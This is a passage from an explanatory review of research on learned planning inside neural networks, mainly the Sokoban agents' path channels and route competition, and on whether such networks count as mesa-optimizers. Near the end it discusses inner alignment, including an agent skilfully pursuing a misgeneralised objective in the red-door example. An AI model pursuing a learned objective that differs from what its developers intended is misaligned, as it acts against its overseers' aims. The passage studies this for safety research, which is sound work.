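The researchers made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short one. The researchers then added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

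| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely across the five sets the researchers tried. The levels had only two sensible routes, so almost any disturbance of the short one could push the agent onto the long one. Even so, the probe vectors did much better in every layer. The researchers had marked only the start of the long route, and in the examples they plotted, the network filled in the rest. The arrows therefore influence further planning as well as the next move.

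The agent never solved another set of corridor levels without thinking steps. Adding the right arrow at the entrance often substituted for those steps and let it solve the levels immediately.

The arrows appear early in training. Bush and colleagues saved the network after every million steps for the first 50 million. The probes' accuracy and the benefit from thinking steps both rose mostly during this period, and the two were strongly correlated across the saved networks. This is consistent with the network using thinking time to improve its plan, but many abilities improve early in training, so the interventions are better evidence.

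### Fifty moves ahead, and walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues trained another DRC network for two billion steps and used similar probes on levels from the hardest standard set. Their box probe correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. They left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming.

Their interventions were a harder test than those in the handmade levels, because they changed plans at arbitrary moments in ordinary play. Changing the planned direction of a box produced the intended move 49.3 per cent of the time. The change often failed when the new move would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate was 82.5 per cent. Changing the agent's planned path worked much less often, at 20.7 per cent by the same measure.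 The plan for the boxes seems to come first, and the agent's path follows from it.

The agent also sometimes walked in a loop, returning to where it had started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that it gives the network time to finish its plan. Each step in their version of the game reduces the reward by 0.1, so a four-step loop loses 0.4 points and is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the 10-point bonus by more than 4 percentage points.

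Several findings support this explanation. Most loops began in the first five steps of a level, when a bad push does the most damage. Plans scored 51 on a 100-point measure of accuracy when a loop began, compared with 68 at similar moments without a loop. During loops, plans improved 60 per cent faster per step than they did outside them. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start of a level eliminated about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent took the same path it had taken after the loop for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

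They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agents stood still, but the total time they spent on loops and standing still stayed about the same.

The pacing isn't necessarily a deliberate pause for planning. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a loop did poorly, so the network may have no internal signal for pacing. Training could have produced the habit by favouring harmless moves whenever no clear plan had formed.

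### How the network builds a route

These experiments located a plan but didn't explain how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read much of the mechanism from the weights. They inspected all 96 of the network's channels and found that 59, the path channels, store future moves. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that the agent will later push a box on that square to the right. The researchers could read these channels without a probe.

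Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves further ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the later push until the first is over, and then a short-term channel takes over.

A route develops in several steps.

1. Kernels that respond to the picture mark the first few squares. They start routes at boxes, in the direction of a push, and at targets, against the direction in which a box would arrive.
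2. Extension kernels lengthen each route by activating the next square along it. Some kernels work forward from boxes and others backward from targets. Kernels that continue straight ahead are stronger than those that turn a corner, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go on.
3. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels. These stop a route from running into places where a box can't go.
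4. The extension kernels also carry negative numbers back along a route, which weakens it from its blocked end.
5. Where short-term channels for different directions are active on the same square, they suppress one another. The strongest remains.

The network can complete a route in fewer steps by working from both ends. Suppose a box stands on square 1 in a row of seven and the target is square 7, so the box needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 6. If the network marks only square 1 and adds one square at a time, it needs five extensions to complete the route. If it also marks square 6 and works backward from there, the two parts meet after two extensions.

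The fourth step lets the network back out of a dead end. Imagine a junction where the "right" channel is at 0.8 and the "down" channel at 0.5. Right wins, and the route grows until it hits a wall. The wall's negative number then spreads back square by square. When it lowers the value for right at the junction to 0.2, down becomes the stronger direction and a new route grows from there. (These numbers are invented. The real network has many channels for each direction.)

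The same kernels are part of a model of the game. They encode that a box pushed right moves one square right, although the network was never trained to predict such effects.

To turn the plan into a move, other channels copy each planned push onto the square where the agent must stand to make it, and add the agent's steps between pushes. Four channels, one per direction, then pick out the move at the agent's current square. Another four spread that move across the whole board for the output layer to read.

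The mechanism also explains why thinking time helps. A kernel can carry activity only one square at a time, so long routes need many passes. On a 20-by-20 board, routes grew by seven to ten squares within the first four steps.

### Taking the mechanism apart

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their channel labels by erasing what selected channels had carried over from earlier computation, while still letting those channels respond to the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent. To check that the difference wasn't due to the larger number of path channels, they erased a random 37 of them, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3 per cent. The path channels therefore hold most of the plan, but the other channels also matter.

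They also edited channels during 10,000 moves to make the agent take a different action. The table includes the earlier probes for comparison.

| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent paths together | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% |
| Box paths, with the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
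| Agent paths, with the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least informative about planning, because those channels sit just before the output and changing them is almost the same as choosing the action. The score for box paths is more informative, but it is only slightly higher than the probe's, so reading the channels directly helped mainly by making the weights between them understandable.

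The researchers also tested the mechanism by altering it. In one large level, the agent extended a route backward from the target, retracted it after reaching a wall, and then found a different route that worked. When the researchers made the negative values at that wall positive, the agent didn't retract the first route, and its plan went straight through the wall.

They repeated this test on 512 levels, at moments when a planned square lost more than half of its activation just after a neighbour had turned negative. Reversing the negative number prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. The lower figure is expected because short-term channels also receive negative numbers from the competition between directions.

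To study the competition between routes, the researchers used a level where a box had two equally short routes, right then down or down then right. Both routes were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both stayed active.

Understanding the kernels also let the researchers get the network to plan longer routes. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer wall, and on much larger boards its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and update the memory by 1.2, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level that it had previously failed. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the detailed account gives 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.) They also had to replace the output layer with a small probe, because the original accepts only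 the training size. The same kernels can therefore build much longer routes, but the network needed these changes to do so.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar mechanisms. An automatic method found short-term and long-term path channels in all of them, along with kernels that extend routes in both directions. Most also had the mutual suppression pattern. The researchers compared channels and weights in these networks but didn't report repeating the erasure experiments.

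### The first route to arrive usually wins

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They found no sign that the network represented two plans at once or assigned values to separate plans.

The 2025 results refute the first of these reasons by showing that competing routes do exist side by side for a while. The earlier probes could easily miss them because they could assign only one direction to each square.

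The second reason still stands. The network does output a value for the current state, which the training algorithm needs. In 2024, a probe could read this value almost perfectly from the whole memory, but it worked nearly as well on the memory averaged over the board. The probe may have been picking up the number of squares on the agent's planned path, since the number of steps left largely determines the remaining reward. Probes of single squares found no pattern that matched the values of different plans.

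When rival routes meet, the network chooses the one with the stronger activation at that point. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with a route of 13 squares and another of 7. They started the network with both routes already drawn except for the last two squares. Both reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a stronger activation, and the network chose it. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the network chose the shorter one.

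So the network usually picks a short route without comparing the routes' lengths. Short routes are complete sooner, and a complete route then suppresses the others. Arbitrary biases also affect the choice. In the level with two equally short routes, the network chose down over right because the channels for down reinforced themselves more strongly.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to Q-values. Targets add positive values to a route and obstacles add negative ones, and these values spread along the route and affect the network's choice. The resemblance is incomplete because each step reduces the reward, so Q-values should be lower on longer routes, but the activations don't reflect this reduction. They indicate roughly whether a route connects and how strongly the network has settled on it.

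This is a restricted kind of explicit search by the definition at the start of this section. The network generates alternatives, which compete until one is kept. An alternative is better if it is unblocked and quick to complete, and the network applies this standard square by square. Whether such a search has an objective is a separate question.

### Local rules for one game

A sceptic could say that this is only a set of local rules that happen to suit Sokoban. Each kernel covers only a square and its neighbours, and no part of the network processes a whole plan at once. The game also suits the network unusually well, because the board is a grid, like the network's memory, and each push affects only nearby squares. Boxes and targets are obvious places to start and finish a route, and Bush and colleagues themselves say that Sokoban is especially well suited to searching from both ends.

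A local process can still be search, depending on what its steps achieve together. Breadth-first search, a textbook method, also spreads from each position to its neighbours one step at a time. Here the steps produce routes through layouts the network has never seen, detect that some are blocked and replace them. A simple habit such as heading straight for the target would fail at the first wall. Guez and colleagues also found that agents trained with four boxes lost only 3.5 per cent of their performance on levels with seven, so the method isn't tied to the exact puzzles in training.

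The objection is stronger against the idea that the network evaluates whole plans. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the agent try indefinitely to put two boxes onto the same target. A search that evaluated complete plans would have rejected this at once. Small changes, such as moving the agent by one square, can also change which plan the network chooses without improving the result. The 2025 paper doesn't explain these changes or what determines when the network switches from one box to another, and it leaves 21 of the 96 channels unlabeled.

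There is some evidence from beyond this design. Bush and colleagues and the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues both found plans in ResNets, which have no memory and must plan afresh before every move. The plan improved from layer to layer within a single pass. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary probing results from a DRC agent in Mini PacMan, a maze game with ghosts. But all of these networks use convolutions, which apply the same weights at every square, and both games take place on grids. Nobody has worked out the mechanism in the ResNets or the Mini PacMan agent as fully as in the Sokoban network.

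None of these studies looked inside a meta-trained or multitask agent. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Fang and Rajan's meta-trained transformer showed no path planning at decision time, but it had learned by imitation rather than from reward.

A meta-trained agent would also face a harder problem. In Sokoban, each move always has the same effect, so training can store that effect in the kernels. The Sokoban network then only has to search, but if the effects of actions changed from task to task, the network would first have to learn them from its context and hold them in its activations.

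## Is any of these mechanisms internal optimization toward an objective?

The competing routes inside the Sokoban network suggest that it is an optimizer, but researchers disagree about what counts as one. They usually start from the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective, and explicitly represents that objective.

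The definition concerns a system's internal structure, so good results alone don't make it an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search. The person who designed it was the optimizer, because they searched through possible designs and chose this one. Similarly, the outer loop optimizes a network's weights, and the trained network may or may not optimize anything itself. If it does, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

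The base objective is what the outer loop rewards, such as average return. The mesa-objective is what the trained network itself uses to choose between options, and only an optimizer has one. A behavioural objective is what an observer could infer from the system's actions alone. Every system has a behavioural objective, even if it doesn't optimize anything, because an observer can always define an objective that gives a score of 1 to whatever the system does.

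Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the two 2016 papers on RL²-type agents were the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers. A commenter in the online discussion *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* countered this kind of evidence by arguing that a bandit player has to look at past rewards to choose well, so seeing a trained network do so is almost no evidence that its weights encode a search algorithm.

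### Reducing an error without choosing between options

A looser use of the term comes from von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences from artificial dynamical systems, with no rewards or actions. Their hypothesis is that such a network fits a small model of the sequence as it reads, by gradient descent on the model's past errors. If the small model predicts the item after s(t) as Φ·s(t), its objective is

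L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s(t+1) − Φ·s(t)‖²

where the sum runs over the pairs of successive items so far.

Suppose the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4, and Φ is a single number that starts at 0. L is then ½ × (2² + 4²) = 10. A gradient step of size 0.1 raises Φ to 1, which lowers L to 2.5 and makes the predicted next item 4. A second step raises Φ to 1.5 and the prediction to 6. If the sequence keeps doubling, the right answer is 8.

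Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one linear-attention layer can take such a step if each prompt column already contains the current item, the previous item and a first prediction. Trained networks seem to build such columns themselves, since a probe could read the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output. The researchers also construct a deeper network whose early layers rescale the data so that a single gradient step is nearly enough. In the example, the ideal rescaling divides the gradient by 1² + 2² = 5, so one step takes Φ from 0 to 2 and the prediction is 8.

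This use differs from the strict one in how the network represents the objective, not in whether it involves iteration. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary training by gradient descent as a search, because it moves through possible weights and improves them according to an objective. The attention layer, however, uses a fixed rule to correct its prediction and never computes the loss of 10 or 2.5. The loss L appears only in the researchers' description of the layer. Taufeeque and colleagues add that fitting a regression in this way isn't agentic behaviour, since the network has no actions to choose.

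In-context TD is even further from the strict definition. It also reduces errors step by step, but in general it doesn't follow the gradient of any function.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski responds that the definition by Hubinger and colleagues covers only one of two kinds of optimization. In selection, a process generates options, gets feedback on each and outputs one. Trying one option doesn't make the others better or worse. In control, there is only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly several paths and keep the best, so each correction affects the outcome.

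Demski classifies the multi-armed bandit as control, though he considers it a borderline case. The arms stay the same however often the player pulls them, as in selection, but the player receives every payoff, good or bad. Any agent that plays bandits is therefore a controller when seen from outside. A chess program is also a controller, because it has to play each game well, but it chooses each move by selection, comparing many lines of play first. Under the strict definition, a meta-trained learner is an optimizer only if it also contains selection.

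A controller can have a goal without searching through possible actions. A thermostat, for example, stores a target temperature and turns the heating on or off. Demski suspects that a guided missile tracks its target with a simple model of the world and calculates its course from a formula. If so, the missile represents both the world and its objective without comparing alternatives.

*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* similarly distinguishes searching things themselves (the territory) from searching a representation of them (the map). To pick a rock from a pile by its weight, one can compare the rocks on a balance, or weigh each rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet. The second method can fail in more ways, for example if the entries are wrong. An agent that explores by pulling arms searches in the territory, as does the depth-first search agent of Yang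 and colleagues, which walks down one branch after another. The strict definition requires a search in the map before the agent moves.

In a later essay, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski applies these ideas to trained networks. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimization algorithm in pursuit of an objective. A mesa-controller is any network that steers effectively towards an objective, whether or not it searches. Demski sees a continuum with brute-force search at one end and decision trees and look-up tables at the other. Between them are Newton's method, which exploits a problem's structure but still takes repeated steps, and then calculus, which gives the solution directly.

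The sequence example shows how gradual the change is. Moving Φ from 0 to 1 to 1.5 looks like a search for the right value. The rescaled step moves Φ directly to 2, which looks more like a formula and gives the better answer.

### Four tests

The strict definition can serve as a checklist of four tests:

1. Options: does the network represent several possible courses of action for the same decision?
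2. Scoring: does it evaluate them by how well they meet an objective?
3. Choice: does the agent take a different option when the scores change?
4. Redirection: if researchers change the represented objective and nothing else, does the agent competently pursue the new one?

The earlier bandit with two pulls left shows what passing would look like. The network that calculates each plan's expected total represents two plans, and it scores starting with the unknown arm at 1.108 and staying with the known arm at 1.10. If researchers swap the two scores, it should pull the known arm. To test redirection, they could change the weight it gives the second payoff from 1 to 0. Only the first pull would then count, so the network should choose the known arm, which pays 0.55, over the unknown one, which pays 0.5 on average.

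The network that follows a memorised rule makes the same choices, but it has no plan scores to exchange and no weight to change.

The scoring test needs care because most policy networks end by computing one number per action and favouring the highest. Image classifiers do the same with labels, and Hubinger and colleagues say that classifiers are generally not optimizers. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses a stricter standard, under which a search evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one. By that standard, an agent's scores have to come from working out how well each option would do.

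A player with a table of Gittins indices is an intermediate case. The indices reflect future reward, but they were calculated in advance for one discount factor. If later rewards should now count for less, the player still follows the old table, so it fails the redirection test.

Redirecting a network toward a different outcome isn't enough by itself to show internal optimization either, because turning the dial does the same to a thermostat. The experimenter also has to change which outcomes the network treats as valuable, not just the rewards it receives. When a bandit arm stops giving rewards, the learner has new evidence about the task, and even a fixed rule such as "switch after a failure" will respond.

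Bush and colleagues used similar criteria for planning in Sokoban. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. These criteria roughly match the tests for options, scoring and choice, but none corresponds to the test for redirection.

### Applying the tests

Nobody appears to have run a full redirection test on any of the mechanisms. The table shows how they do on the other three.

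| Mechanism | Several options | Scored by an objective | Scores decide the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent belief tracking | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| In-context TD | No | No | No actions |
| Transformer in open grids | No sign of several routes | No | No |
| Transformer in tree mazes | Only one route exists | No | No |
| Depth-first search by walking | Only in the environment | No | No |
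| Sokoban network | Yes | Partly | Yes, square by square |

A belief lists possible facts, such as which coin is in play, and how likely each one is. It doesn't score possible actions, so the network still has to get from the belief to an action. It could do this without comparing plans, as the optimal bandit players of Mikulik and colleagues did. In the two-step task, the evidence favours a learned rule that maps beliefs to actions. The predictive agent of Kuo and colleagues contains decoders that estimate the reward of an action, which a planner could use, but the layers that choose its actions don't receive the decoders' output.

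In Wang and colleagues' in-context TD result, each layer corrects a single estimate, so there are no options to compare. The versions for control come closer to internal optimization. Mo and colleagues' network compares candidate next actions, but only to form a learning target, and outside code chooses what the agent does. The network and this code together might pass the tests for options, scoring and choice, but that would be because a programmer wrote the comparison.

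In an open grid, Fang and Rajan's transformer heads in the direction of the goal on its internal map, much like a guided missile. Demski points out that a system can store its knowledge of the goal separately from its knowledge of the world and combine the two without a search, and this transformer may be an example. Moving the goal on the map would be an informative experiment, but if the agent followed, that would only show that it responds to a changed target, as a thermostat does. In the tree mazes, the network computes a route in advance but has no other route to compare it with.

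The Sokoban network represents rival routes side by side, and stronger activations suppress weaker ones. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a "model organism of mesa-optimization" and say it answers the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They cite its planning process and what they consider a learned value function, the strength of the activations along a route.

Unlike the training reward, these activations do not reflect the penalty for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the mismatch as harmless, but it makes the mesa-objective harder to identify. An observer would include a preference for short routes in the agent's behavioural objective. That preference comes from the speed at which routes grow inside the network, not from the scores, so the scores represent at most part of that objective.

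### Are Sokoban's targets a goal or a rule?

A redirection test on this network would have to change its objective, and the obvious place to look for the objective is the network's representation of the targets. Eight channels mainly mark where the targets are, though some also mark boxes or the agent.

Several facts suggest that the targets work as a represented goal. The network can plan towards a target on almost any square, and it uses the same kernels to extend and prune the route wherever the target is. The goal also seems separate from the current plan, since the agent usually still solved the level by a longer route when Bush and colleagues steered it off a short one.

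However, this shows only that the goal's location can vary. The rule that boxes belong on targets may be fixed in the weights, spread over the many kernels that start routes at targets and stop them there. Taufeeque and colleagues haven't identified a separate place where the network stores the value of having a box on a target. A target may be like the ball in Pong. The ball's position also determines what a trained agent does, but the agent may have only learned how to respond to it.

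The main interventions by both teams changed routes or next moves, not the targets. A natural next experiment would be to change the target channels, but researchers might also have to change the signal from the picture. The kernels that start routes at a target respond to the picture, which enters every layer on every pass, so routes would keep starting at the real target even if the target channels marked another square.

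If the agent then pushed a box to the new square, it would be doing what it always does when a level has a target there. A harder test would change what counts as success, for example by making the agent move boxes off the targets and leave them on the floor. But the rules were the same in every training level, so training did little to favor storing the objective separately from the computations that pursue it. The test could therefore fail because the network has no separate representation of the objective to edit.

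The network is therefore a borderline case under the strict definition. It searches, but it might represent its objective only partly. Taufeeque and colleagues leave the question of what goal a model has to further research.

### If it acts optimally, does the mechanism matter?

There is a good case for calling the belief-tracking agents optimizers anyway. They earn close to the highest possible average reward on tasks they have never seen. Their behavioural objective is nontrivial, because "gets as much reward as possible" predicts their choices across thousands of bandits with different odds. An observer who knew nothing about networks would find this the simplest explanation of those choices.

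Demski makes a similar argument about safety. If a mesa-searcher and a mesa-controller are equally effective, he writes, "they're equally concerning", because what matters is the consequences, and these don't depend on whether the network compared options first. He also doubts that anyone can say where search ends, since methods range continuously from brute force to look-up tables. Even Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

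One difficulty with this broader view is that it excludes very little. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* reports Richard Ngo's objection that any highly competent policy would count as a mesa-controller. Demski responds by requiring that the system isn't completely short-sighted, which rules out a program that only answers each question as well as it can. He leaves open exactly what "short-sighted" should mean. Adam Shimi suggests defining the category by whether a system is goal-directed, but "goal-directed" would need a definition too.

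A more serious problem is that two networks can be equally effective in training and not elsewhere. Suppose the known arm in the two-pull bandit paid 0.55 throughout training and now pays 0.7. The network with the memorised rule still tries the unknown arm first, for an expected total of

0.5 + 0.5 × (2/3) + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.183

The network that evaluates plans pulls the known arm twice and gets 1.40. Because the networks made the same choices during training, one could have predicted this difference from a description of their internal mechanisms but not from a record of those choices.

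An optimizer can also pursue the wrong objective skilfully, which a collection of habits is less likely to do. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching the door in a maze. All the doors are red during training, but later the doors are blue and there are red objects elsewhere in the maze. An agent whose mesa-objective is to reach doors will go to the blue door, while one whose mesa-objective is to reach red things will navigate to the red objects just as skilfully. An agent that has only learned to turn towards any red it sees might also reach them in an open room, but it would get stuck if it first had to move away from a red object to reach it.

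Demski accepts part of this. He expects realistic controllers to compress what they have learned, so they too could generalise competently in the wrong direction. But he also sees a reason to care whether a network represents its objective explicitly. If it represents that objective incorrectly, many of its mistakes on unfamiliar tasks could serve the same goal. He sees little reason to expect such consistency without an explicit representation.

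So the mechanism matters for predicting behaviour outside training, though it may not matter on the training tasks themselves. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* argues that when developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it, training will generally produce well-tuned heuristics rather than search. Chess and Go are exceptions, since the best programs for them have long searched while they play. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* adds that the case for learned search is weaker when a network can use only a fixed amount of computation, as is true of most neural networks.

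This fits the findings so far. A short bandit task has so few combinations of counts that training can build in a good response to each. Sokoban has far too many layouts for that. The Sokoban network does a fixed amount of computation per move, but its memory lets it spread a search over several moves. The competition between routes appeared early in training. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how strongly each direction's channels reinforced themselves and suppressed the others, and the full pattern was present after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

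### An experiment that could tell them apart

A meta-trained agent whose goals change from task to task would be a better test of redirection. Researchers could train one on reward alone, in mazes with loops and several routes. Each maze would contain objects such as lamps and keys, and the agent could collect only one per episode. The reward for each kind of object would differ between mazes. The agent would have to learn both the layout and the rewards from its context, so training would favor storing the rewards in its activations, separately from the layout.

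The researchers would then freeze the weights and let the agent explore a new maze until it had found everything. They would locate the activations that encode a lamp's reward and replace them with activations from another run in which lamps gave a different reward. The map and the agent's position would stay the same.

Suppose a key that pays 0.7 is three steps away and a lamp is six steps away, with a discount of 0.9 per step. The key is worth 0.7 × 0.9³ = 0.510, and the lamp is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.531 times its payoff. An agent that compares these values should go for the lamp only if its edited payoff is above 0.96. In another maze, where the lamp is five steps away and the key is still three, the threshold should fall to 0.86. An agent that simply goes to whatever pays most would switch at 0.7 in both mazes. The researchers could see which pattern the agent follows by testing many edited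 payoffs in layouts that weren't part of the training.

Even the right thresholds wouldn't prove that the agent searches for routes, because it might have learned a formula that estimates the distance to each object directly. The researchers would also have to look for several routes in its activations before it moves. If they found two routes to the lamp, they could lower the score of the better one and check whether the agent took the other. They could also block attention or recurrent connections between the middle parts of a route to see whether the agent's estimate for the whole route depends on them.

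Two comparison networks would help to interpret a failure to redirect the meta-trained agent by editing the payoffs. One would have a built-in tree search, like TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues give as an example of an optimizer by design. The other would learn by imitation to follow a fixed rule that earns about the same reward on the training mazes. If the edit didn't redirect the search network, the editing method would be at fault. If it redirected the search network but not the rule-follower, a failure in the meta-trained agent would be evidence against a represented objective.

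The agent might also pass the redirection test but show no sign of considering alternative routes. It would then be a mesa-controller with an explicit goal. Hubinger and colleagues would not count it as an optimizer, even though it would pursue a new goal just as competently if someone changed its current one.
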